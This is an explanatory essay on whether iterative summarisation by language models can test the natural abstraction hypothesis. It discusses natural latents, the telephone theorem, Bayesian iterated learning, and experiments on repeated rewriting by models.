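# Is iterative summarisation a worthwhile way to test the natural abstraction hypothesis?

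## The hypothesis and the proposed test

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has low-dimensional summaries that are enough to predict distant events, that humans use these summaries as their ordinary concepts, and that a wide range of learners converge on them. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), has developed it over several years. People care about trees, cars and other people rather than arrangements of particles, so a machine that acts on human wishes needs those concepts in roughly their human form. If the hypothesis is true, capable systems will tend to acquire them anyway.

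Iterative summarisation is one way to look for such convergence. A language model (a neural network that produces text) summarises a document, then summarises its own summary, and repeats until the content stops changing. Experimenters can run the same procedure with several models and check whether they all finish with the same content. The test needs no access to a model's internals and takes little computation beyond generating the text. How much it could reveal depends on exactly what the hypothesis is.

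### Three sub-claims and a box of gas

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three sub-claims, and a box of gas illustrates all three. A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each. In Wentworth's simplified version, the molecules are balls that bounce around a box without losing energy. Any uncertainty about their initial state grows with every collision, until an observer can't usefully predict where any one ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, and they are all an outside observer can use to predict, for example, the force on a piston. The same is true of temperature, which follows from the energy for a given amount of gas.

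*Abstractability* is the claim that for most physical systems, as for the gas, the information that matters far away (in space, time or some other sense) fits into a summary much smaller than the system. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. People spoke of hot and cold, for example, long before anybody knew about molecules. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries, so a very different mind studying the gas would also end up with something like temperature.

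Wentworth regarded the first two as empirical and the third as closer to mathematics, where the work would be proving theorems once experiments had shown which were worth proving. He also wrote that researchers still lacked the tools for a test. His long-run aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and reports them in a standard format. Researchers could then apply it to the real world and check whether the abstractions it finds match human concepts.

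Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, read the convergence claim as saying that most cognitive systems learn subsets of one roughly discrete set of concepts, so different minds need not have the same concepts. In their example of a rotating gear, one system may track its angle and speed and another its mass or temperature, but none will track the thermal motion of a particular atom. Discreteness is a separate assumption. Without it, a system could track any weighted mixture of the gear's speed and temperature, the weights could vary smoothly from one system to the next, and no two systems would need to track the same quantity.

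Both points affect how to interpret a summarisation experiment. Two models that keep different facts from the same document may have different subsets of the same shared abstractions, so their disagreement does not refute the hypothesis. Final summaries that varied continuously, each a slightly different blend of the source's contents, would be stronger evidence against it.

### Natural latents

The mathematical version of the idea uses latent variables, which are unobserved quantities included in a model to explain what is observed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider a system with parts X₁, …, Xₙ and a latent variable Λ. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

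The first is mediation. Once Λ is known, the parts carry no further information about one another:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Each part is enough, alone, to determine Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = … = fₙ(Xₙ)

Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theory allows a small error ε. For redundancy, this means H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε for every part Xⱼ, where H(Λ | Xⱼ) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing Xⱼ. Temperature approximately meets both conditions for well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. It can be estimated from any chunk, and once it is known, the molecular details of one chunk don't help predict those of another.

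A die of unknown bias shows why the choice of parts matters. If it is rolled 1,000 times, the rolls are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them. But a single roll reveals very little about the bias, and redundancy therefore fails if each roll counts as a part. The forum version of *Natural Latents* instead groups the rolls into two batches of 500. Each batch gives a decent estimate of the bias (for a fair die, the share of sixes has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points), which makes the bias an approximate natural latent between the batches. This is why a natural latent is informally described as something one can recover from any sufficiently large subset of the parts.

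The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose somebody flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average of about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. So the majority is redundant, but it does not mediate, because 900 heads in the first batch make about 900 heads likely in the second, and "mostly heads" omits that information. A summary of a text can fail in the same way if it keeps a point that every part of the source supports but loses most of what the parts share.

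The two conditions matter because of a theorem about translation between agents. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which mediates between the two parts. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Everything that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent, because it mediates. Alice can read her latent off either part, so it is among the things they share, and Bob's latent therefore determines it. Conversely, only a natural latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, since each trivially mediates, so a latent with this guarantee must be a function of each, which makes it redundant by definition.

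The theorem assumes that the agents already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the system into parts. A natural latent need not exist, and an exact one exists only where the parts become independent given some deterministic constraint that ties them together. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that wherever a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too. According to a correction in the forum version, the proof has a fatal flaw, so the problem remains open.

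The forum version offers two intuitions for why minds should use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that has to make predictions through a narrow channel will tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so a system that cannot safely depend on any single input will tend to track it. A length limit on a summary is also a narrow channel, which is probably the best theoretical reason to expect useful results from the summarisation test. But this intuition is about systems under pressure to predict. A language model asked for a summary is under pressure to write what readers accept as a summary, which may be different.

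### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

Similar minds might agree for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, therefore proposes the weaker claim that learners under similar pressures and with similar data reach similar abstractions, but may stop agreeing when those conditions change. The post compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike because they all had to move fast through water. But their shared shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks.

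Some of the pressures on learners are close to universal. Computation uses energy, so every learner gains from compressing its data. Treating an apple as one object with a position and a momentum, for example, makes its description far shorter. Other conditions are more local, such as the scale at which an agent lives, its senses and, for language models, an environment made up largely of human writing.

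A standard image classifier agrees with people about which ordinary photographs show an apple, but a barely visible, deliberate change to the pixels can make it confidently label an apple as a toaster. The post contrasts this with work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on the same image at several resolutions at once and required a consistent answer. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could recognise, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur. On the post's interpretation, classifiers could learn the human-like concept, but only with a particular constraint on their architecture.

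Agreement between similar learners supports the weaker convergent abstraction hypothesis without establishing the stronger natural abstraction hypothesis. Suppose that five language models, all trained on much the same web text, reduce a news report to the same few facts. Both hypotheses make that result about equally probable, so it does little to favour one over the other. The agreement would favour the stronger hypothesis only if it persisted across changes in the factors that matter under the weaker one, such as architecture, training data, objective and the amount of optimisation pressure.

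Some readers doubted that there are two separate hypotheses. One replied under the post that the evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are two sides of the same phenomenon. This argument is persuasive for wings and for temperature, but less so for language models, because their shared environment includes human prose with human habits of emphasis, and agreement on those habits would reveal little about physics. Another reader argued that the pressures that matter are nearly universal ones, to predict well and to use little time and space, and that a claim of convergence is weaker if learners have to share more than these. An experimenter could measure how many shared conditions can be removed before the learners stop agreeing.

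### The procedure

No standard protocol exists for the test. In its basic form it would run as follows.

1. The experimenter chooses a source text, for instance a 2,000-word laboratory account of a sealed flask of gas that somebody heated until it burst.
2. The model receives the text together with a fixed prompt. The wording matters, because a request for the main events and a request for whatever would help to predict what happened next will not preserve the same things.
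3. The prompt sets a length limit, which may be a ceiling (at most 100 words) or a ratio (half the length of the input).
4. The output becomes the next input, with the same prompt and without the original text. Writing T₀ for the source and S for the act of summarising, the summarisation chain is T₁ = S(T₀), T₂ = S(T₁), and so on.
5. The chain stops when successive texts differ in content by less than a stated tolerance, several times in a row, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. The experimenter might measure the difference by counting the factual statements that two texts have in common, or by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. If the content has settled, the result is a stable summary.
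6. The experimenter repeats the chain with the same model, because models usually pick their words with some randomness, and with other accounts of the same event. Then other models run the same chains, and the experimenter compares where they end.

Even the length limit can decide the outcome. If each summary must be half as long as the last, the 2,000-word account shrinks to about two words after ten rounds, leaving almost nothing to compare. If the limit is instead fixed at 100 words, almost all the compression happens in the first round. The model can then return its input unchanged, which makes the chain look stable only because the model is copying. Lowering the limit in stages would avoid both problems, but the schedule would be one more arbitrary choice.

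Researchers on text summarisation also use the name "iterative summarisation" for a different procedure. In *SummIt*, Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2023) have a model draft a summary and then refine it over several rounds. *Chain of Summaries* (2025) describes a similar loop, which improves a draft according to how well it answers automatically generated questions. Both methods are meant to produce a better summary of the original, so a later draft can restore information that an early one missed. In a summarisation chain, the model sees the original only at the first step, so anything a step drops can return only if the model guesses it.

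### What the chains could measure

An experimenter could take at least three different measurements from this set-up, and they bear on different sub-claims.

Stability is the easiest to obtain, but it bears only loosely on abstractability. That sub-claim is about physical systems, and the source text is already a human product. Whoever wrote the account of the flask had reduced some 10²² molecules to a temperature, a pressure and a bang before any model processed it. Stability is also too weak a criterion, because a model that answered every document with "something happened" would produce perfectly stable summaries. A test of abstractability must also check whether the summary is sufficient, meaning that someone with only the final text can predict things it does not mention.

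A related experiment shows how one might check this. In *Oversight of automated research via summarisation*, a strong model learns from examples to translate phrases of an artificial language into English, then writes a short summary of how to do it. A weaker model attempts the same task with the summary but without the examples. The experimenters generated 48 such languages, with rules drawn from a catalogue of real languages. The experiment uses only one round of summarising rather than a chain, but it scores a summary by how useful it is to another model, which is much closer to Wentworth's notion of an abstraction than a count of unchanged sentences.

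Cross-model agreement is the degree to which chains run by different models end in the same content. It is evidence about convergence, but only across the range of learners tested. If people also wrote chains from the same sources, comparing them with the models' chains would bear on human-compatibility too. A fair match would be weak evidence, though, because the models learned to write from human text and almost any view would predict it.

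The remaining measurement is correspondence, which is whether the content of the stable summary matches the abstractions the model computes with. This comes closest to what Wentworth means by convergence, since his sub-claim is about what systems learn and use. It also bears on human-compatibility, because the summary is in human words and a match would link those words to something inside the model. The chains cannot measure correspondence, because two language models can write the same sentence about a flask of gas and arrive at it by different computations. Wentworth and Lorell start from a similar point, which they credit to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures. To measure correspondence, an experimenter has to examine internal representations, the patterns of activation by which a model encodes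 something while it computes. The test then takes more work and is no longer purely behavioural.

### The state of the direct evidence

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses iterative summarisation expressly to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, and the proposal has no identifiable founding paper or post. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research agenda, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on it and lists eight outputs. Most are theoretical, some are about comparing representations, and none of the titles suggests a summarisation experiment.

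Some researchers have run chains for other purposes. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovac and colleagues, 2025) studied how text changes as it passes from one language model to the next. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues) found that distortion accumulates when texts are translated repeatedly. These experiments bear on whether chains settle and where they drift, but they were not designed to separate the structure of the world from the tendencies of the models. For now, the cases for and against the summarisation test rest on theory and on evidence from experiments like these.

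Researchers could also test the hypothesis in two other ways. The first is to compare the internal representations of trained models directly. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that in a few such studies, more powerful models seemed to resemble one another more than weaker ones did. The second is to train models in a simulated environment whose abstractions are known in advance, then check whether the models learn them. Wentworth proposed this experiment in 2021 as a test of convergence.

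## What theory says a stable summary can show

A length limit may push one summary towards the abstractions in a text, but that is no reason to summarise the summary. The argument for repetition comes from Wentworth's telephone theorem, which describes what information survives passing through many stages. The main objection comes from cognitive science, where researchers pass material along chains of people to learn about the people. The mathematics is closely related, but the theorem suggests that the end of a chain reflects the source, while the cognitive science work suggests that it reflects the summariser.

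### The telephone theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth starts from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The original words are usually lost by the end, but a listener might still guess the message's length, because each player passes on the length fairly reliably. Wentworth models much of the physical world the same way. For example, a toaster warms a distant thermometer through many layers of air, and each layer affects the thermometer only through the layers after it.

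Sequences like these are Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before it. A summarisation chain is also a Markov chain if the model has access to only the latest summary at each step, so the theorem applies to it directly.

The proof starts from mutual information, written I(T₀; Tₙ). Suppose an experimenter picks the source T₀ at random from a large collection. The mutual information is the average number of bits by which reading the nth summary reduces somebody's uncertainty about which source it was. A summariser that sees only the latest text has no other information about the source, so this quantity can only stay level or fall:

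I(T₀; T₁) ≥ I(T₀; T₂) ≥ I(T₀; T₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

This is the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. A quantity that never rises and never goes below zero must level off. Once it has nearly done so, each further step passes on almost all of what remains.

Wentworth adds that information can cross a step without loss only if some quantity has the same value on both sides. Formally, there are functions fₙ such that, in the limit,

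fₙ(Tₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Tₙ₊₁)

and everything Tₙ reveals about T₀, it reveals through fₙ(Tₙ). He calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. In the box of gas, the constraints are the conservation of energy, of the number of molecules and of volume.

The case for the summarisation test is an analogy. Wentworth believes that most human abstractions summarise the information that is relevant at a distance. If he is right, a long chain of summaries might act like distance and reduce a text to its abstractions. He does not make this argument himself, but it is a natural way to apply the theorem.

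A calculation with invented numbers shows how sharply repeated summarisation can sort facts. Suppose that a source contains 20 durable facts, which survive each step with probability 0.99, and 20 fragile ones, which survive each step with probability 0.9, and that a lost fact never returns. The first summary keeps about 20 durable facts and 18 fragile ones, so it barely separates them. The probability of surviving 20 steps is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 for a durable fact and 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 for a fragile one, so about 16 durable facts and 2 fragile ones remain.

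### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about infinitely long chains. A fact with a retention rate of 0.99 per step has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500, so in the limit both kinds of fact disappear. The experiment relies on a difference between them that exists only at intermediate lengths, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the result depends partly on when the experimenter chooses to stop.

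The theorem also doesn't imply that what survives is small. A model that returned its input word for word would preserve all the information forever and still satisfy the theorem. In the summarisation test, the final text is short because the experimenter imposed a length limit, so its shortness is no evidence that the world itself permits compact summaries, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds.

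The conserved quantity need not resemble a meaningful concept such as temperature either. In the proof, fₙ(Tₙ) is P(T₀ | Tₙ), the probability of each possible source given the nth text. One commenter on the post said this makes the mathematics seem close to a tautology. Whatever the current state implies about the start of the chain is enough to predict that start, and the uncertainty about it must eventually stop growing.

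The same reader noticed that the theorem is about what we can learn about one fixed starting point from ever more distant states, whereas an abstraction of a nearby object is supposed to help predict many different things far away. For a chain of summaries, the theorem therefore bears on how well we can identify the source document from the final text, not on whether that text would help anyone predict other things, such as when the next flask will burst.

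The equality may also be inexact at every finite step. In Wentworth's example, somebody cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third, with a random error of standard deviation σ in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. After 20 rounds, a typical string is off by about 4.5σ, but the average of the roughly one million strings is off by only about σ. The average carries information about the original length indefinitely because there are so many copies.

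A single chain of short texts has little room for such redundancy, but an experimenter could get some of the same benefit by running many chains from one source. If a fact has a 0.9 chance of surviving each step, it would appear at the end of about six of 50 chains of 20 steps. The share of chains that keep a fact measures how durable the fact is, and would be more informative than the content of any one final text.

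### The summariser decides what survives

The laws of physics govern every step in the gas, so what the steps conserve is a fact about gases. Retention rates in a summarisation chain depend on the model, the prompt and the length limit as well as on the subject. If the prompt asks for the main events, a model might keep the bursting of the flask 99% of the time and the last pressure reading 90% of the time. If the prompt asks for whatever would help to predict when a second flask will burst, those rates might be reversed. The two prompts would usually produce very different summaries of the same account after 20 steps.

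Some kind of settling is also guaranteed, because there are only finitely many texts of at most 100 words. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a chain of summaries under that limit must eventually repeat an earlier text, and from then on it stays at one text or cycles through a loop. If the output is partly random, the chain eventually enters a set of texts that it never leaves. This would be true even if the source were a string of random words. Settling could take far longer than any real experiment, so its speed is informative, but mostly about the model.

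Some regularities across many summaries may also have little to do with the subject being summarised. In *Coarse-graining, scale invariance, and emergence of summarization in narratives*, Zhong, Can and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of a story as a hierarchy of key points, each standing for a stretch of the text. Under certain conditions, the distribution of the share of the story that each point covers approaches a universal form. They found similar distributions in people's recall of stories. Two language models could both match this pattern closely while disagreeing about what the story was about.

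### Iterated learning

Cognitive scientists have a theory of iterated learning, the process in which one learner's output becomes the next learner's input. They first used it to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where a chain of learners ends up if each one follows Bayes' rule.

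Each learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability P(h) of every hypothesis h before any data arrive. The prior expresses the learner's inductive bias, meaning what it tends to conclude when the data don't settle the matter. After seeing data d, the learner computes the posterior probability of each hypothesis, which is proportional to P(d | h) × P(h). It then samples from the posterior, picking one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities, and uses that hypothesis to generate data for the next learner.

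Griffiths and Kalish proved that, along a chain of learners, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, so the original data have no lasting effect. Their intuitive explanation is that the data enter the chain only once, while the prior acts at every step.

Two hypotheses about the flask are enough to show this. Under A, pressure burst the flask, and under B, a crack in the glass did. Every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.8 and B a prior probability of 0.2. Each passes on a single clue, which points to the hypothesis that the learner holds 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. After a clue that points to A, the posterior probability of A is

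(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90

and after a clue that points to B, it is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The next learner therefore holds A with probability 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.63 ≈ 0.82 if the current learner holds A, and 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.63 ≈ 0.71 if the current learner holds B. Repeating the calculation gives the following probabilities that a learner holds A.

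| Steps from the start | Chain starts with A | Chain starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| 2 | 0.802 | 0.791 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

After three steps, the chain is at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, whatever happened to the flask. An observer who saw only the late learners could work out their prior quite accurately but would learn almost nothing about the accident.

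The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. In this example, even a clue that points to B leaves A with a probability of 0.63, so every learner chooses A. The chain is stable, and it would agree completely with a chain of any other such learners whose prior for A was above 0.7. But with a prior of 0.6, each learner would follow the latest clue, and the chain would spend half its time at each hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish found that for these learners, the outcome also depends on how much data passes between them and how noisy it is. For learners who sample, the amount of data affects only how quickly the chain reaches the prior. If summarisers choose the most probable hypothesis, changing the length limit could therefore change where chains end.

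Experiments with people fit the theory. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) ran chains in which participants learned how one quantity depends on another, and the chains converged to the participants' inductive biases. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) describes chains in which people repeated spoken sentences to one another, as in the game Telephone. The researchers treated the resulting sentences as a sample of what English speakers expect to hear. In both studies, the chain's output was evidence about the people in it.

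### Do language models behave like these learners?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question and estimated that the answers stopped changing systematically after 1 to 11 steps.

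The most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. GPT-4 did better on how long pharaohs reigned, which people tend to overestimate. The researchers also used the priors to predict GPT-4's other judgements about cause and effect. These predictions were more accurate than those from a uniform prior on three of four measures, though mostly by small margins.

Zhu and Griffiths say their key assumption is that a language model is approximately a Bayesian learner that samples from its posterior. Cui and Yu tested this assumption in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025), using a coin task from Zhu and Griffiths' study. The model sees how many of 10 flips came up heads and predicts the number of heads in the next 100. A program then generates 10 new flips with the predicted proportion of heads. In Zhu and Griffiths' chains, the predictions gathered near "always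 heads" and "always tails", and they interpreted this pattern as GPT-4's prior.

Cui and Yu showed that a model could produce this pattern without any such prior. Suppose it generates each set of 10 flips using the proportion of heads in the previous set as the probability of heads. Eventually all 10 flips will come up the same, and every later set will be identical. A chain that starts from 7 heads in 10 ends at "always heads" with probability 0.7. Their remedy is to vary the starting point, because if the model samples from a posterior, the chains should end in the same distribution from every reasonable start.

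Of the six models they tested, GPT-4o mini failed this check, and its results closely matched the prediction for a model that repeats proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 always drifted to one extreme, apparently because they avoided predicting the other. All six passed on the lifespan task, so the same model can behave differently on different tasks. Neither study involved summarising, and the models date from 2024, so these results don't show how current models behave when they write summaries.

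The theory of Griffiths and Kalish rests on several assumptions, and a summarisation chain seems to meet only some of them.

| Assumption | Does a summarisation chain meet it? |
|---|---|
| All learners have the same prior and the same procedure | Yes, if one model runs the whole chain with a fixed prompt and length limit. No, if models take turns or the limit tightens in stages. |
| Each learner sees only what the previous one produced | Yes, if every step is a fresh conversation. |
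| Learners know how hypotheses generate data | Doubtful. The theory treats data as a random product of a hypothesis, but a summary is a deliberate selection. |
| Learners sample from their posterior | Unknown for summaries, and variable in other tasks. |
| The chain can move from any state to any other | Probably not within a practical number of steps. |

The last assumption matters most. Griffiths and Kalish call a state that a chain enters and never leaves a "sink". If there are several sinks, where the chain ends depends on where it starts. Summaries of different subjects probably act as sinks in practice. A model given a text about a flask of gas will write another text about a flask of gas, even if it would rarely choose that subject unprompted. So the chain is unlikely to return completely to the prior in 20 steps. The prior could still affect which details of the accident the model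 keeps, and could lead it to add a cause if the text no longer mentions one.

### Separating the source from the prior

Wentworth has also proposed a definition of abstraction that closely resembles iterated learning. He defines it as the information about a system that persists when one repeatedly redraws each part at random, given the current state of the other parts. *Natural Abstractions* notes that this is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard method in statistics. Griffiths and Kalish had shown that iterated learning with sampling is also a form of Gibbs sampling. Statisticians usually want such a process to lose information about its starting point quickly, whereas Wentworth is interested in the information it loses slowly or never.

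In his version, however, each redraw follows the system's own probabilities, whereas in a summarisation chain it follows the model's. The two would give similar results only if the model's expectations matched the world, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test.

An experimenter can adapt Cui and Yu's check to separate the two influences by running chains from many different sources and comparing the final summaries. Content that appears regardless of the source must come from the model, the prompt or the length limit, while anything that varies with the source comes from the source, although the model still selected which parts survived.

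A chain that converges to the model's prior could still be informative. A language model learns much of its prior from text about the world, and the pharaoh example suggests that this prior can be accurate. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about what learners come to expect, so a prior shared by very different learners would be evidence for it. But models that learned from similar text will also share its conventions for writing summaries.

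### Stability and natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Markov chains in which one component of the state stays fixed for a long time while the rest gets scrambled. The fixed component is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and a much later one. An observer can determine it from either state, and nothing else about the first state helps to predict the later one.

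The stable content of a summarisation chain may therefore be a natural latent, but only between a source and its own later summaries. That makes it a property of the summarising process, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns variables that connect different parts of the world. Two invented examples show that stable content need not be a natural latent between parts of the world, and that such a latent need not stay stable under summarisation.

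Suppose only one sentence in the account of the flask names the technician who lit the burner. A model might keep the name at every step, perhaps because summaries of accidents often include who was involved. The name would then be stable, but it would fail the redundancy condition because nobody could recover it from the rest of the account.

Conversely, suppose the source is a list of 1,000 rolls of a biased die, where the bias is approximately a natural latent between the two halves of the list. A model might summarise the list as "somebody rolled a die 1,000 times and recorded the results". This first summary already omits the bias, and it could easily remain unchanged for the next 20 steps.

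### Summarising separate parts

The natural-latent conditions suggest a test closer to the hypothesis than repeatedly summarising the whole source. The experimenter divides the source into parts, has a model summarise each part in a separate conversation, and checks whether the summaries have the same content. This design is an inference from the definitions and has no established protocol.

The parts should correspond to separate things in the world, such as readings from two instruments or reports by two witnesses. Two halves of one article are a poor choice because an author may repeat the same point in both. A few large parts are better than many small ones because Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds grow with the number of parts. Statements that every summary supports are candidates for a natural latent.

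The experimenter has to allow for sampling error when deciding whether two summaries agree. For example, perfectly accurate summaries of two batches of 500 die rolls would often differ by two or three percentage points in the share of sixes, and this would not be evidence against redundancy.

The shared content also has to meet the mediation condition. Call the two parts X₁ and X₂, and the content that their summaries share Λ. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the experimenter can measure how well it predicts X₂ from Λ alone, and then from Λ and X₁ together. The average value of

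log P(X₂ | Λ, X₁) − log P(X₂ | Λ)

estimates how much the two parts still share once Λ is given, as far as that model can tell. A value near zero suggests that Λ captures almost everything that connects them. A large value means that the summaries left something out. "Something happened" would pass the redundancy check but fail here, because X₁ would still contain a great deal that helps to predict X₂. Shared style and vocabulary would also raise the value, which is another reason to use records by different authors. If a company does not give access to its model's probabilities, the experimenter could ask questions about X₂ instead and compare the scores.

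Agreement between the parts could still come from the summariser's prior. In the flask example, two chains that retain no information about their sources agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the learners always choose the most probable hypothesis, they agree every time. The experimenter therefore needs a baseline, which could be the agreement between parts of different sources of the same kind, such as the first half of one flask's record and the second half of another's. Only agreement above this baseline is evidence that the parts share something the summaries have captured.

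This test needs only one round of summarising. More rounds could make the texts shorter and easier to compare, but each would also increase the influence of the model's prior. In theory, short chains are therefore better for learning about the source, while long chains are better for learning about the model.

A list of die rolls would be a good first trial, because the experimenter knows in advance that the die's bias is the natural latent. If a model failed to report similar biases for the two halves of the list, the model or the prompt would be at fault, so a negative result on a more complicated source would be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

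## What happens when language models rewrite text repeatedly

Theory suggests that where a summarisation chain ends up depends on both the source and the summariser, but it can't predict how much each contributes. The best evidence comes from experiments in which models repeatedly rewrite their own output. Perez and colleagues tried three kinds of rewriting, and Mohamed and colleagues had models translate texts out of English and back. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied paraphrasing, and *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied editing. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), Ghafouri and Ferrara came close to summarising by telling each model to pass on only the important parts of a message.

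| Experiment | Instruction | Models | Source texts | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it | Six, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 | 20 scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments | 50 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Translate into another language and back | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, sometimes with Gemma 2 9B | 450 passages from book summaries, film scripts and news | 100 |
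| Wang and colleagues | Paraphrase | Eight, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o | English sentences and paragraphs, Chinese sentences | 15 |
| Wu and colleagues | Improve the writing and keep all the content | GPT-5.5 | 65 abstracts of conference papers | 10 |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Share the important parts with the next AI agent | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Short texts written for the experiment | 100 |

### Whether the wording settles

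GPT-5.5's edits quickly became smaller. Wu and colleagues measured each edit as the number of characters changed divided by the text's length. At a temperature of 0, which is meant to remove randomness from the model's word choices, the first edit changed about 6% of an abstract on average and the tenth about 0.03%. At the default temperature, the edits shrank towards about 0.7%, and the excess above that level fell by roughly 60% each round.

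A text that the model leaves unchanged in one round may still change later. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 main chains had a round with no edits, but in 19 of those the model was editing again in the last round. This also happened in four chains at a temperature of 0. Waiting for several unchanged rounds, as in the procedure described earlier, guards against stopping too early.

The abstracts did not converge on one another. The model had instructions not to change the content and saw each paper's title in every round, and each abstract settled close to its starting point. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as a judge, found the meaning intact in all ten chains it examined and gave all ten final versions full marks for clarity, conciseness and scientific style. The chains may therefore have moved towards a shared style, but a five-point scale is too coarse to show how similar they became.

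A chain of rewrites may never settle on one text if the instruction demands a change. When Wang and colleagues asked models to paraphrase text repeatedly, the models soon began to alternate between two versions. GPT-4o mini, for example, called the US Senate filibuster a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority" in one round, a "protection" against "overpowering the minority" in the next, and then a "safeguard" again. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between each text and the one two rounds earlier was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o mini.

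Part of this regularity came from the method. At each step the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the one the model rated most probable. The cycles weakened when they picked one at random instead. But a cycle remained when they raised the temperature or asked for more varied vocabulary and sentence structure. When they asked for more variety, texts two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase.

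Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to the fact that paraphrasing is reversible, since the original text is a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. They found similar patterns in other reversible tasks, such as translation. Nobody can reconstruct a long document from a short summary, so cycles are unlikely while the texts in a summarisation chain are still getting shorter. Once the text fits within the length limit, summarising it again amounts to paraphrasing it, and cycles could begin. An experimenter who compared only the wording of consecutive texts might then conclude that the chain had never settled, even if its factual content had stopped changing.

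Smaller and older models can drift for much longer. When Mohamed and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B rephrase 30 news passages, the texts were still losing accuracy after 100 rounds. In a related test, Llama translated between English and French. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. GPT-5.5 may have settled faster because it is a better model or because its task was easier, and these experiments don't show which.

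### Convergence of style

An attractor is a text, or a property of texts, towards which chains drift from many starting points. To look for attractors, Perez and colleagues measured four properties of each text: toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line through the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

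The slope s measures how much of the difference between source texts remains after a chain, from almost all of it when s is close to 1 to almost none when s is close to 0. The researchers defined an attractor's strength as 1 − s and its position as I / (1 − s), which is the value that the line leaves unchanged. Suppose that I = 0.4 and s = 0.2 for positivity, on a scale from −1 to 1. The attractor then has a strength of 0.8 and a position of 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.3 after a chain of 50 rounds and 0.46 after 50 more.

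Toxicity had the strongest attractors, falling quickly to almost zero whatever the source text. Attraction was stronger when models had more freedom. It was strongest when they continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it.

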